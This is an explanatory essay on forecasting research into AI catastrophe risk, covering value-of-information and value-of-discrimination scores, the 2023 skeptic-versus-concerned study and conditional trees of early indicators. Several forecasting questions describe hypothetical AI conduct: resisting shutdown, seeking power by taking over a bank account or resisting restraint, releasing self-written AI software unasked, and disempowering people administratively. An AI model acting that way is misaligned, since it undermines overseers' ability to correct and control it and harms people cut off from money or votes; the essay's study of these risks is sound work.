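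The concerned group's top question has a median VOI forty times that of the skeptics' top question, but a median POM only about twice as high. VOI is the better measure of how much a question moves the probability of disaster, while POM is more useful for finding out what would change skeptics' minds.

The scale can even change whether two people seem to be converging. If a few quiet years take a concerned person from 25% to 24% and a skeptic from 0.1% to 0.01%, the gap between them narrows by nearly a percentage point, but J rises from 0.63 to 0.84 because the skeptic thinks catastrophe is ten times less likely than before. Someone deciding how much to spend on AI safety might see a little convergence, while someone trying to understand how the two people think would see them moving apart.

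### Whose probability of the crux

The two people in a pair usually disagree about how likely the crux is, but VOD requires a single probability. FRI prefers to combine their estimates using the geometric mean of odds because, as Rosenberg and colleagues put it, probabilities are "more multiplicative than additive". The result can be a probability that neither person holds, as in the AGI example, where 99% and 1% become 50%.

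Blake and Yael's result depends heavily on this choice. J should fall by about 9.6% if we use Blake's 15%, but rise by about 0.2% if we use Yael's 31.5%. Blake expects Yael's forecast to fall after METR fails to find the abilities, while Yael, like any consistent forecaster, doesn't expect it to change on average. So Yael would have no reason to think that the study's best convergent crux would bring the two of them closer. The 5.35% is a compromise between their expectations, and it exists only because they disagree about what METR will find.

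VOI normally uses a person's own probability of the crux, so it measures how much that person expects to learn. To measure how much the concerned group expects the skeptics to learn, Rosenberg and colleagues kept the size of the skeptics' possible changes but weighted them by the concerned group's probabilities. The skeptics' median VOI for the METR question rose more than a hundredfold, from 0.00000076 to 0.000091, and the question moved from eighth place to second. The skeptics think a positive finding is so unlikely that they expect to learn almost nothing, whereas the concerned group expects them to be surprised. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that differences like this are opportunities for a bet.

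### Medians of people and of pairs

FRI summarized each question by its median score, which keeps one participant's extreme score from deciding the result. But the median can hide large effects on a minority of participants. In a group of eleven, a question that would greatly change five people's forecasts and leave the other six unchanged has a median VOI of zero.

The people in the median pair also aren't the median forecasters. Blake gave the METR finding a 15% chance, while the median skeptic gave it 1%. Blake's forecast would hardly change if METR found the abilities, while the median skeptic's would rise from 0.1% to 1%. The median pair also depends on whether VOD is measured by POM or raw. Blake and Yael are the median pair by POM, with a raw VOD of 0.026, but the median raw VOD across the 121 pairs is 0.018.

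Combining medians as if they were one person's forecasts can mislead readers, because the medians describe different participants. In the study's figures for the METR question, the median forecast among concerned participants is 25% today, 25% if METR finds the abilities, and 22.78% if it doesn't. Their median probability for the finding itself is 25%. No consistent person could hold all of these views, because today's forecast has to be the weighted average of the two conditional forecasts, which is about 23.3%.

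To see how much the rankings depended on which eleven people were in each group, FRI drew many new groups of eleven from the same participants, allowing repeats, and recalculated the scores. The concerned group's top few questions ranked consistently high. For the skeptics, the order of most of the list looked like noise, and one question about regulation scored higher than the question ranked directly below it in only about half of the new groups. The method doesn't capture how the scores would differ among people unlike the participants, so the real uncertainty is larger.

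### Two readings of the same question

Participants could read FRI's conditional questions in two ways. They could consider only the event's own effect on the risk, with everything else unchanged, or they could consider the risk in a world where the event had happened, including whatever else the event would imply about that world. For example, strict AI regulation by the US government might make catastrophe less likely, but its passage might also mean that AI had done something frightening enough to make politicians act.

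Rosenberg and colleagues concluded from participants' written explanations that most were taking everything into account. That is the right interpretation for predicting how people's views will change, but it means we can't infer from the scores whether an event would be good or bad in itself. A participant who would be more worried after the regulation passed might still want it to pass.

Opposite considerations can also cancel out. A concerned participant with the alias Riley thought that a positive finding from METR would make a good policy response more likely but would also mean that dangerous AI was coming sooner, and wrote, "I don't know how it all washes out". A question can have a VOI near zero because someone thinks it is irrelevant, or because they think it matters a lot in two opposite ways. In the second case, a more specific question might have been a very good crux. If one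 member of a pair considers only the event's direct effect while the other considers everything it would signal, their different readings of the question will show up in VOD as a disagreement about AI.

### What a score for one question leaves out

FRI scored each question separately and didn't ask for forecasts that assumed several answers at once, so the scores can't simply be added up. If two questions each score 5% but are sure to have the same answer, the pair also scores 5%, because learning the second answer adds no information.

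Two cruxes can also be worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Suppose a restaurant will reopen as either a steakhouse or a vegan café, and the building next door will fill up with either meat-eaters or vegans. The restaurant will survive if the two match and fail otherwise. If all four combinations are equally likely, you learn nothing about the restaurant's chances from either fact alone, but you can tell whether it will survive once you know both. AI risk may work partly like this, since the danger from a capable system depends on how well people can control it. The low scores of individual cruxes are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that near-term events as a whole would leave the disagreement in place.

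Between 2023 and 2024, Rajashree Agrawal and a collaborator tried to capture more of how a person thinks, as they describe in the Effective Altruism Forum post *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*. They first ask an expert for a rough forecast on the ultimate question, say 10%. Then they ask about a related event, including what the expert would forecast on the ultimate question if the event didn't happen, a number that FRI calculated instead of asking for. The answers might imply a forecast of 13%. FRI's method can't reveal such a mismatch, because it uses the original 10% to calculate the missing number. Agrawal and the collaborator treat the mismatch as useful, because it suggests that thinking about the event has changed the expert's mind.

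The interviewers then ask what would change the expert's mind about the related event, and so on, until they have a branching diagram of the expert's reasoning. They weight each link by mutual information, which measures how much knowing the answer to one question reduces uncertainty about the answer to another. For consistent forecasts, this equals the value of information (VOI). Two people can then compare their diagrams, and might find that they rely on different events or that one has left out something the other considers crucial. Each can also put their own probabilities into the other's diagram and see what forecast results.

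VOI and VOD can't detect when people divide up the world differently. Agrawal and a collaborator imagine Arjun, who thinks about several government crises in terms of general institutional competence, and Bernice, who judges the government's effectiveness in each crisis separately. Questions about two of the crises would be nearly redundant for Arjun, but each would matter separately to Bernice. The two of them might still give both questions identical VOI scores, and the difference would show up only if someone asked them how the answers were related.

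The drawback is that ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, too many for anyone to forecast each one carefully. A diagram avoids this by assuming that most questions affect each other only through a few links, but the participants have to choose the links and may disagree about them. FRI made a similar compromise in the parallel project that supplied some of the crux ideas it considered for the 2023 study. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues asked AI experts for simplified networks of linked questions, and they also used VOI to judge those questions.

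Agrawal and the collaborator have so far tried their approach only on a small scale. At the 2023 forecasting conference Manifest, they gave people hard long-range questions, such as what share of the world's married couples will be same-sex couples in 2050. Half the participants wrote cruxes, and the other half judged them by making forecasts. The judges didn't know that a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task had written some of the cruxes. On average, the model's cruxes scored as more informative than the people's. A single session with a few participants is weak evidence of AI models' skill at writing cruxes, but it shows that strangers can use the scoring method quickly.

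A question can also score well as a crux without its answer explaining anything about the risk. Someone who trusts a group of experts will learn a lot from hearing that they have changed their minds, and questions about this did very well in the 2023 study. That person would know how worried to be, but not what the experts had found out. *The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* rates the FRI study above other forecasting projects in this respect, but complains that its cruxes still don't help outsiders update their own models of the world. It also quotes the forecaster Eli Lifland as saying that AI safety needs deep research on specific topics more than "shallow guesses". For most of its questions, FRI has only the flash forecasts and brief notes on the reasons behind them.

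## Conditional trees: experts build chains of early indicators

The 2023 study relied on FRI staff to pick promising cruxes from a long list of ideas. FRI had been testing a more systematic way to find good questions since May 2022, and published the results in August 2024. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed experts one at a time about what they might see on the way to an AI catastrophe, then measured how informative the resulting questions were. Unlike in an adversarial collaboration, the experts didn't have to argue with an opponent or agree on a test. The ultimate question was also narrower than in 2023. It was whether AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100, which leaves out a permanent collapse with more survivors.

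A conditional tree is a simplified Bayesian network, a diagram that links uncertain events and shows how much each one changes the probability of the others. In a tree, each answer leads to another question, and the last is the ultimate question. For the restaurant, the first question might be whether the landlord renews the lease, and the next whether he raises the rent. Each path ends with its own forecast of whether the restaurant will still be open in five years.

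### From interviews to questions

McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters. They wanted people with high and low estimates of the risk, and people who expected fast and slow AI progress. But they found the experts through their funder and their own contacts, and 13 of the 21 put the chance of extinction above 10%, while only one put it below 1%.

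Each interview lasted about an hour. After giving a forecast of extinction by 2100, the interviewee thought of events that could happen by a first date, usually 2030, and would raise that forecast a lot. Each event had to be at least 10% likely. The interviewee chose the best one, described it in detail, and said what the forecast would be if it happened. They then repeated the exercise for two later dates, by default 2050 and 2070. FRI let people choose other dates after finding that the default dates didn't suit those who expected powerful AI soon. It also offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions.

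One interviewee's chain began with AI systems locking many people out of some important part of life by 2030, followed by a feeble response. By 2050, AI would control many things in the physical world, people would be dying as a result, and the response would again be inadequate. By 2070, there would still be no highly capable AI that was "aligned", meaning its goals matched what people intended.

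FRI staff turned these ideas into 75 forecasting questions with exact rules. The first event in this chain became "administrative disempowerment", which would count as having occurred if any one of five things happened in a single country by 2030. For example, AI systems might cut 1% of the population off from their money for a year, or stop 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Staff also loosened some of the interviewees' conditions, because a question that everyone expects to resolve the same way has little value.

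Eight superforecasters then made forecasts on all 75 questions, spending about a minute on each. FRI had five colleagues and collaborators who knew the concerned experts well guess which questions those experts would find informative, rather than asking the experts to make the forecasts themselves. Eleven of the questions, along with two popular ones from the forecasting website Metaculus, went into a longer survey that allowed about 20 minutes per question. The superforecasters answered all thirteen. Eleven concerned experts answered three or six each, so only four to six experts judged any one question. The superforecasters later rated two more of the expert-derived questions and eight more popular ones.

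### One path through the tree

Only the superforecasters' tree is complete, with four questions. The two due by 2030 are whether administrative disempowerment will occur and whether a panel of biologists will judge that someone could cheaply create a pathogen capable of threatening human extinction. The two due by 2050 are whether AI will kill more than a million people without any human intending it, followed by an ineffective response, and whether developers will try to disable or destroy an AI that cost at least $5 million because it sought power, for example by taking over a bank account or resisting efforts to restrain it. FRI left out a question that scored well, on whether revenue from deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, would at least double every two years until 2030.

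Four yes-or-no questions have 16 possible combinations of answers. In early 2024, months after the main survey, seven of the superforecasters gave each combination a probability, with the total adding up to 100%, and forecast the chance of extinction if that combination occurred.

The superforecasters' overall forecast of extinction was 0.94%. They gave a 2.82% chance to the path on which the panel says yes about the pathogen by 2030 and AI then kills a million people by 2050. If that path occurred, their forecast of extinction was 6.21%. The path therefore contributes 0.175 percentage points (2.82% × 6.21%), almost a fifth of the total risk. The remaining 0.765 points are spread over all other possibilities, which have a combined probability of 97.18%, so learning that the world was not on this path would lower the forecast only to about 0.79%.

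If all four events happened, the superforecasters' forecast would be 10.7 times higher, or about 10%, which is still below the concerned experts' average forecast of 16.8% in the main survey. If none happened, the superforecasters' forecast would fall to about 0.3%.

FRI published a similar diagram for the experts, but no expert forecast combinations of events, so it isn't a true tree. For each of three questions, McCaslin and colleagues multiplied the experts' average forecast of extinction by the average factor by which each answer would change it. The diagram doesn't show how likely the experts would consider extinction if two of the events happened.

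### Expert questions and popular questions

To test whether the interviews were worthwhile, McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 expert-derived questions with ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold. The superforecasters rated all 23 by value of information, as a percentage of the maximum (POM). Nine of the 13 expert-derived questions scored higher than every popular question. Among questions due by 2030, the expert-derived ones were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). Among later questions, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

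The popular questions scored very badly. Whether AI would be able to make a full-length film in 2028 and whether a language model would beat a top chess grandmaster both scored 0.00%. The best of them scored 0.28%, and it asked whether OpenAI would announce by mid-2027 that it had solved the core technical problems of aligning a superintelligence.

The comparison favored the expert-derived questions, though, because most of them had been screened using quick forecasts from the same superforecasters, while FRI chose the popular ones by how many people had engaged with them. As a check, FRI had included two questions drawn at random from the bottom half of the expert-derived set. They scored 0.02% and 0.26%, no better than the best popular questions. Much of the advantage may therefore have come from the screening, which a forecasting website could do without interviewing anyone.

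The score for administrative disempowerment, 3.55%, also depends almost entirely on one superforecaster. That person thought the event 0.5% likely, but would raise their forecast of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Since 0.5% of 10% is 0.05%, half of their total extinction risk came from scenarios in which the event happens. Red flags usually score badly, but this one scored 25% on that person's forecasts. The average score for the other seven superforecasters was about 0.5%. Without the one extreme answer, the ninefold advantage would be roughly sixfold.

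The experts rated only two of the popular questions. One asked whether a machine would outscore at least two of three graduate students on a demanding exam before 2040. The experts ranked it third of the thirteen questions, and the superforecasters ranked it next to last.

### What each group found informative

For seven of the questions, the table gives the average POM score and the average factor by which a yes answer would multiply a person's forecast of extinction.

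| Question | Due by | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative disempowerment | 2030 | 3.55% (×13.4) | 1.26% (×1.9) |
| Deep-learning revenue doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% (×2.5) | 0.64% (×1.2) |
| Extinction-level pathogen judged feasible | 2030 | 1.37% (×1.9) | 0.18% (×0.8) |
| Machine matches graduate students on an exam | 2040 | 0.14% (×1.0) | 4.19% (×1.4) |
| AI shut down for seeking power | 2050 | 1.59% (×2.4) | 3.00% (×1.4) |
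| High AI spending, alignment hard, little political attention | 2070 | 0.54% (×1.3) | 10.19% (×4.2) |
| No aligned AGI | 2070 | 0.37% (×0.8) | 14.71% (×1.5) |

The experts and the superforecasters both ranked administrative disempowerment first among the questions due by 2030, and both thought the question about an AI being shut down for seeking power was fairly informative. They disagreed about most alignment questions. Fifteen of the 21 experts had named a sign of trouble with alignment in their interviews, and the two questions the experts scored highest both involved alignment. The superforecasters preferred questions about AI doing concrete harm.

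Superforecasters and experts seem to have interpreted a yes on the aligned AGI question differently. The question resolves as yes if no system by 2070 is both highly capable and aligned, which could happen either because every highly capable system is misaligned or because nobody has built one. A yes would make the superforecasters slightly less worried, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest that they took it as a sign that AGI hadn't arrived. It would make the experts more worried, presumably because most of them expected AGI by then. Asking first whether AGI existed, and then whether it was aligned, might have shown how much of this disagreement was about timing.

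The groups also differed on when useful evidence would arrive. The superforecasters' averages were 1.2% for expert-derived questions due by 2030 and 1.5% for later ones, a difference too small to be meaningful. The experts' averages were 0.63% and 5.9%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.043) that held up when McCaslin and colleagues removed any one question or expert. The experts, who were the more worried group, therefore expected to learn little by 2030 from questions that experts had written to be informative.

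### Where the method breaks

A long chain can make an event seem more likely than it is. FRI let interviewees apply the 10% threshold assuming that the earlier events in their chain had happened. If each of three events is 10% likely given the ones before it, the chance of all three is one in a thousand. An expert imagining that future might find the last event plausible, but seen from today it is a red flag. The interviewers found that people tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events, and said they should have asked for the probability of each one during the interview.

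Averaging can also distort a tree. McCaslin and colleagues averaged the superforecasters' probabilities for each combination, separately averaged their forecasts of extinction in that combination, and multiplied the two averages, which can give a different result from averaging each person's own overall forecast. Based on the individual changes the paper reports, the seven superforecasters' own forecasts could average at most about 0.8%, but the tree begins at 0.94%. This can happen when one person considers a combination unlikely but very dangerous while others consider it likelier and less dangerous, because the calculation applies the others' higher probability to the first person's extinction forecast. One superforecaster had also gone from 1% to 4.2% since the main survey, and that forecast alone contributes 0.6 percentage points to an average of seven people.

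The scores weren't stable either. For the questions due by 2030, the correlation between the superforecasters' quick scores and their careful ones two months later was 0.03. The person responsible for the high score on administrative disempowerment gave it 1.8% the first time and 25% the second. All the superforecasters first scored the deep-learning revenue question at zero, but it later ranked second. Some of these changes may reflect more careful thought or events in the news, but the scores changed so much that the ranking of individual questions isn't very informative. After correction for the number of comparisons, none of the differences between individual questions within either group was statistically significant.

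The questions also depend heavily on whom FRI interviewed. A single chain, which began with administrative disempowerment and came from one of the 24 interviewees, supplied the top 2030 question for both groups, the superforecasters' top question about later years and the experts' top question overall. A slightly different sample might have produced a noticeably worse set. FRI's screening could also have lost good questions. Colleagues standing in for the experts predicted the experts' views on the 2030 questions so badly that a question about AI systems buying goods on their own, drawn at random from the bottom half, came second with the experts. Because interviewers usually asked for events that would raise the risk, the method was poorly suited to finding signs that would reassure people.

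FRI hoped more forecasters would help. On the day it published the study, McCaslin and colleagues opened a Metaculus series with the ultimate question, four of the most informative indicators, and four pairs of conditional forecasts linking them. Few people took part. In January 2025, the 16 forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment* put the chance at 7.9%, compared with 16% among the study's superforecasters and 37% among its experts. Metaculus' *Between 2023 and 2030, will revenue from deep learning double every two* (2024) had 29 forecasters and stood at 40% in November 2025, after moving 20 points in a week.

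The ultimate question did a little better, with 44 forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* in January 2025. Their median was 1% and their mean 19.1%, so some must have given very high numbers. Only two people had traded in Manifold's *Conditional on the following events, before 2100, will AI cause the human*, a market on how each indicator would change the risk, so its prices are almost uninformative. By contrast, more than a thousand had traded on the question about the AI-made film, which the superforecasters had found worthless as an indicator.

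### Agreement with the 2023 study

Both studies found that less worried people looked for concrete harms, while more worried people looked for advanced capabilities or alignment problems. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that skeptics see alignment as an ordinary technical problem that people will solve when they need to. In 2023, later questions could also matter a great deal to the concerned side, as the one about very fast economic growth before 2070 did for Vincent and Stella.

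This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems because many of the same people took part in both studies. All eight superforecasters had been skeptics in the 2023 study, and they answered the main survey soon after eight weeks of debate. FRI drew the eleven experts from its list of candidates for the concerned group. The POM scores also aren't directly comparable, since the 2023 study reported medians and the trees study reported means, which a single extreme answer can raise enough to put a question at the top. The trees study also used value of discrimination (VOD) in its screening round. Administrative disempowerment ranked first by VOD among the questions due by 2030, and the question about aligned AGI ranked first among the later ones. But the concerned side of that calculation came from the five people standing in for the experts.

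The studies gave different results on warning shots, which are harmful incidents that might alert people to a greater danger. In the experts' diagram, extinction is more than twice as likely with administrative disempowerment as without it. Will Aldred, commenting on the summary by McCaslin and colleagues, asked why the experts were so confident, since such an event might also frighten governments into acting. Avital Morris, a co-author of the study, replied that only a handful of experts had answered, and that they might not expect people to react strongly to AI systems freezing bank accounts or blocking votes. In 2023, the concerned group said that warning shots that killed many people or did great damage would lower their forecast, mostly because of the response they would provoke.

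## Why evidence due by 2030 explained so little

FRI's participants forecast 36 questions due by 2030, and the best question would remove only about 5% of the median pair's disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues list some possible reasons. The skeptics' forecasts were so low that the skeptics could hardly expect to raise them much. The years before 2030 are a small part of the time left until 2100. The two sides may have pictured different events when they read the same question. And there may be a better question that nobody thought of. Rosenberg and colleagues don't estimate how much each reason contributes, but their published forecasts allow some rough estimates.

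### What a skeptic can consistently expect

Since a consistent person's forecast today is the weighted average of the forecasts they might hold later, the average change they expect is zero:

P(C) × [P(U if C) − P(U)] + P(not C) × [P(U if not C) − P(U)] = 0

The rule covers everything a person might learn by 2030, not just the answer to one question. Now let q be the chance that someone at 0.1% today will be at 1% or higher in 2030. Since no forecast can fall below zero,

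0.1% ≥ q × 1%, and so q ≤ 10%.

The median skeptic was at 0.1%, so a consistent median skeptic could not give more than a 10% chance to reaching even 1%.

A forecast should equal its expected future value, and one skeptic realized during a call that theirs probably didn't. This person guessed there was about a 50% chance that events over the next seven years would change their forecast, and thought any change would almost certainly be upward. A forecast with a good chance of rising and almost no chance of falling is lower than its expected future value, so the skeptic concluded that theirs was probably too low already and raised it tenfold. Rises and falls don't have to be equally likely, though. A skeptic can expect a 1% chance of a large rise and a 99% chance of a tiny fall, as the median skeptic roughly did on the METR question.

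This rule explains why the two sides weren't going to converge on a middle estimate. A skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can lower that estimate by at most 0.1 percentage points, so the possible rises, weighted by their probability, can't add up to more than 0.1 points either. If the skeptic expects the gap to narrow much, they must expect the concerned side to move. A concerned person at 25% can expect much larger changes in their own estimate, and could consistently expect a 25% chance of becoming certain of catastrophe and a 75% chance of ruling it out.

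But the rule doesn't explain why the skeptics' own questions scored so low. A question with a 10% chance of raising a skeptic's forecast from 0.1% to 1%, and a 90% chance of lowering it to zero, would score 29% of the maximum possible value of information. The skeptics' best question was whether the median superforecaster from the XPT would, in 2030, put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more, and its median score was 1.15%. The median skeptic gave this a 5% chance and would have raised their own forecast to 1% if it happened, which uses about half of what the rule allows. The METR question uses about a tenth. These figures are rough because the medians combine answers from different people, but the skeptics could have found much better questions without contradicting themselves.

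The limit also applies only to what skeptics expect, and they may be wrong. If the median concerned participant is right, there is a one-in-four chance of the METR finding, which would raise the median skeptic's forecast tenfold.

### Whether it will happen and what it would mean

Two people can disagree about the ultimate question because they disagree about whether C will happen, or because they disagree about what would follow from either answer. A little algebra separates the two. Call the difference between someone's forecast if C happens and their forecast if it doesn't the "effect" of C. For two people, A and B, the gap P_A(U) − P_B(U) is exactly equal to the sum of

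- [P_A(C) − P_B(C)] × the average of the two effects,
- the average P(C) × the difference between their forecasts if C happens, and
- the average P(not C) × the difference between their forecasts if C doesn't happen.

Only the top line depends on disagreement about whether C will happen. For Blake and Yael, the median pair on the METR question, the probabilities of C differ by 16.5 points. The effect of a positive finding is 11.1 points for Yael and 0.024 points for Blake, an average of about 5.6. Multiplying 16.5% by 5.6 points gives 0.9 points, or 4% of the 22.7-point gap. Another 7.0 points come from their different forecasts if METR finds the abilities, and 14.7 from their different forecasts if it doesn't.

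We get the same result if we imagine each adopting the other's probability. If Yael accepted Blake's 15% for the METR finding, her forecast of catastrophe would fall by 1.8 points. If Blake accepted Yael's 31.5%, his would rise by 0.004 points. The two changes average 0.9 points in size. The gap would also shrink by 0.9 points in expectation if we used the plain average of their probabilities for C, which is why this figure is close to the earlier estimates based on value of discrimination.

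The table applies the same calculation to other pairs whose forecasts Rosenberg and colleagues published. All figures are in percentage points.

| Pair (skeptic, concerned) | Question due by 2030 | Gap today | Due to whether it will happen | Due to what it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake, Yael | METR finds dangerous abilities | 22.7 | 0.9 | 21.8 |
| Flint, Riley | METR finds dangerous abilities | 28.9 | 3.1 | 25.8 |
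| Ash, Pascal | An AI writes and releases better AI software, unasked | 8.9 | 1.3 | 7.6 |
| Flint, Yael | A robot assembles a complex model car from instructions | 16.4 | −1.1 | 17.5 |
| Claire, Riley | Three of five named alignment researchers halve their forecasts of catastrophe | 30.0 | −1.8 | 31.8 |

Flint and Riley put the chance of a positive METR finding at 1% and 55%, but this disagreement accounts for only about a tenth of the gap between their forecasts, because a positive finding would move Flint's from 1.1% to 1.3%. Negative numbers mark disagreements that currently make the gap smaller. For example, Riley sees a 20% chance that the alignment researchers will become much less worried, while Claire gives it 1% and wouldn't change her forecast if it happened. That possibility lowers Riley's current forecast. If the researchers don't change their minds, Riley's forecast will rise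 from 30% to about 34%, further from Claire's.

These five pairs aren't a random sample of the 121, and three people appear twice, but the algebra applies to every pair. If two people give C the same probability, each expects their own forecast to stay the same on average, so they can't expect the gap between them to shrink. The same holds for the logarithmic measure that FRI used, so a question can be a convergent crux only if the two people give it different probabilities.

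Two people have a worldview difference when they read the same event differently because they start from different general assumptions or trust different kinds of evidence. Such a difference would appear in the last column of the table. *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (Molly, 2025), a version of the post by Agrawal and a collaborator, describes a ladder of predictability, with weather near the top, elections in the middle, and new technologies and their effects on society at the bottom. At the bottom, experts disagree about what causes what as well as about probabilities. Blake and Yael's numbers seem to reflect this kind of disagreement.

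They don't prove it, though, because the last column also includes ordinary disagreements about later events, such as whether AI systems will acquire these abilities in the 2040s. The result also depends on the choice of C. If C were the catastrophe itself, the entire gap would come from disagreement about whether it will happen. The split shows how much of a disagreement is about one particular question, and the remainder isn't a measure of worldview.

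### The years after 2030

The project took place in 2023, so the participants' questions covered about seven of the 77 years until 2100. Suppose someone put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 25% and thought the risk was the same every year. Seven years without a catastrophe would lower their forecast only to about 23%, which is close to what the median concerned participant would forecast if METR found nothing.

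The concerned participants' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, which makes the years before 2030 look more important than if the danger were spread evenly. But someone who expects this in 2045 and sees few warning signs by 2030 could move the date to 2055 and keep nearly all of the risk before 2100. Reassuring news has to be about more than timing to reduce the forecast much.

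There is some direct evidence that the early deadline reduced the concerned group's scores. For that group, the study's only later question, about very fast economic growth before 2070, had a median score of 8.93% of the maximum, compared with 2.43% for their best question due by 2030. By their own forecasts, the experts in the conditional trees study would also learn much more from later questions.

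With the skeptics, by contrast, the growth question scored only 0.02% despite the extra 40 years. For the median pair, it was also among the questions that would widen the disagreement most, by about 5%. The long wait probably explains much of the concerned group's low scores, but it can't explain those of the skeptics, and later evidence may not bring the two sides closer.

### Different events behind the same words

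A question about an AI resisting shutdown could describe a system that holds out against powerful governments, or one that technically meets the criteria in a test. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is likely may picture the first, while a skeptic may picture the second. Rosenberg and colleagues credit this point to Alex Lawsen, who commented on the study.

Suppose Ana and Ben agree that the restaurant has an 80% chance of surviving if the landlord grants a five-year lease, and a 30% chance if he only extends the old lease month by month. Ana thinks a renewal has a 90% chance of being for five years, and Ben thinks it has a 10% chance. If they are told only that the lease will be renewed, Ana puts the restaurant's chance of surviving at 75% and Ben puts it at 35%. They seem to disagree by 40 points about what a renewal would mean for the restaurant, but they would agree once they read the signed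 lease.

The participants' comments show signs of this. A skeptic with the alias James wasn't alarmed by the METR question because the abilities might exist in a weak form ("Yes, but only barely") and because nothing in the question required an AI to use them or harm anyone. Wesley, a concerned participant, said the forecast depended heavily on what would count as resisting shutdown.

The worst case was a question about whether there would be at least four peer-reviewed examples of AI models independently pursuing the intermediate goals that the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. Both groups considered the theory important, but the question had no value for the median member of either. One concerned participant thought such examples would be easy to produce, and a skeptic had already reviewed a paper that claimed to have one. Wesley thought the answer depended so much on who was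 judging that the forecast was "essentially meaningless".

The rule from the beginning of this section limits how much of Blake and Yael's disagreement could come from wording. Under the most generous assumption, Blake would also have gone to 30.5% if he had pictured the same event as Yael. Because his overall forecast is 0.2%, he couldn't have given that event more than about a 0.7% chance. With these numbers, disagreement about whether the event will happen would account for about 6.4 points of the gap, or 28%, instead of 0.9 points. The remaining 16 points would come from the case in which METR finds nothing, which would leave Yael at 19.4% and Blake near zero. Careless wording could therefore make near-term questions look several times less useful than they are, but it couldn't account for most of this pair's disagreement.

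### Ten minutes or an hour

Most of the forecasts were quick. For three questions, FRI collected ten-minute forecasts and later asked participants to spend about an hour on a similar version. The table gives the group medians. The last column is the median pair's value of discrimination as a share of the maximum, where a negative score means that learning the answer is expected to increase the pair's disagreement.

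| Question and time spent | Concerned: chance of yes | Concerned: catastrophe if yes | Skeptics: chance of yes | Skeptics: catastrophe if yes | Value of discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating warning shots, 10 minutes | 9% | 37% | 0.2% | 0.32% | 1.01% |
| Escalating warning shots, 1 hour | 5% | 17% | 0.25% | 1.30% | −0.89% |
| METR finding, 10 minutes | 40% | 20% | 1% | 0.25% | 5.69% |
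| METR finding, 1 hour | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1.00% | 5.35% |
| New US AI policies, 10 minutes | 65% | 20% | 15% | 0.10% | −7.10% |
| New US AI policies, 1 hour | 36% | 18% | 50% | 0.10% | 0.05% |

The warning-shot question described two AI-caused disasters within three years. The first would kill at least 10,000 people or do $1 billion of damage, and the second would be ten times as large. This was one of the concerned group's biggest red flags in their quick forecasts, but in the hour-long forecasts a yes lowered the group's median forecast of catastrophe instead of raising it. Individual forecasts varied widely around the median, with one concerned participant going to 90% and another to 6%. Extra time may not be the only reason for the change, because FRI had also clarified the question by then, specifying, for example, that AI drones in the war in Ukraine wouldn't count. The group's median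 value of information was almost the same both times, at 0.00048 and 0.00049, because that score ignores whether a forecast rises or falls.

The policy question asked about twelve ideas from a list by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy. The quick version required the US to adopt four of them, and the longer version five. The higher threshold should have made a yes less likely, but the skeptics' median rose from 15% to 50%. The concerned group's median fell from 65% to 36%, leaving it below the skeptics'.

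An individual score can easily be wrong, and the near-zero correlation between quick and careful scores in the conditional trees study is another reason to distrust such scores. But better forecasts would not necessarily have revealed strong cruxes. The METR question kept its score, and the other two ended up near zero. The 13 incoherent sets of forecasts that FRI dropped are too few to change the overall result.

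A more serious problem is that people may not know what will change their minds. The concerned participants had generally said that particular policies would make little difference to them, yet three of the six who lowered their forecasts gave the political or public response to AI as a reason. Rosenberg and colleagues consider this inconsistent. The two may not strictly contradict each other, because someone can be very reassured by a sudden increase in political attention without caring much about any one policy. But the gap between the groups' medians shrank by about 5 points in two months, while the best crux was expected to close only about 1 point of the median pair's gap by the end of 2030. If the participants underestimated how much ordinary news would move them, the scores understate how much near-term events can change forecasts. It's hard to say by how much, because there is little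 research on how accurately people make this kind of conditional forecast.

### Several events at once

FRI didn't ask participants what they would think if several of the events happened, or if none did, so Rosenberg and colleagues say they don't know how the cruxes would interact. The events are probably related, because an AI is more likely to write and release its own software in a world where METR finds dangerous abilities. But nobody knows how strongly the participants thought they were related.

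The largest gap in the evidence is the combined value of the questions, which could be much less or much more than the sum of their scores. A crude sum still gives some idea of how much they could contribute. If we count the METR question once, the positive (convergent) median scores for value of discrimination on questions due by 2030 add up to about 21% of the maximum, and the negative (divergent) ones to about −30%. The scores come from different pairs of people, so neither total is a precise estimate. But even if all the convergent questions were independent, about four-fifths of the disagreement would remain, and the divergent questions could cancel out the reduction. The set as a whole would bring people together only if the answers were worth much more in combination than separately.

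Choosing a different question for each person helps somewhat. The median participant's best question was worth 5.29% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.53% among the skeptics. These figures are probably too high, because the best of 37 noisy scores is likely to be partly luck. The best question also varied between pairs. The METR question was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 pairs, and the other 72 had their best results on about twenty other questions. A long list of questions that each work for a few pairs might reduce more disagreement than searching for one that works for everybody.

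### Could there be a better question?

The participants may have missed a much better crux, and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has invited readers to suggest one. But FRI argues that people who disagree a lot probably don't have a single question that would significantly reduce their disagreement, because if they did, "they would already disagree less".

This explanation has some merit. A skeptic who thought an event was fairly likely and would mean disaster would already forecast a high risk. People who have spent eight weeks discussing the same public information about the next few years may well have come to similar views about what will happen.

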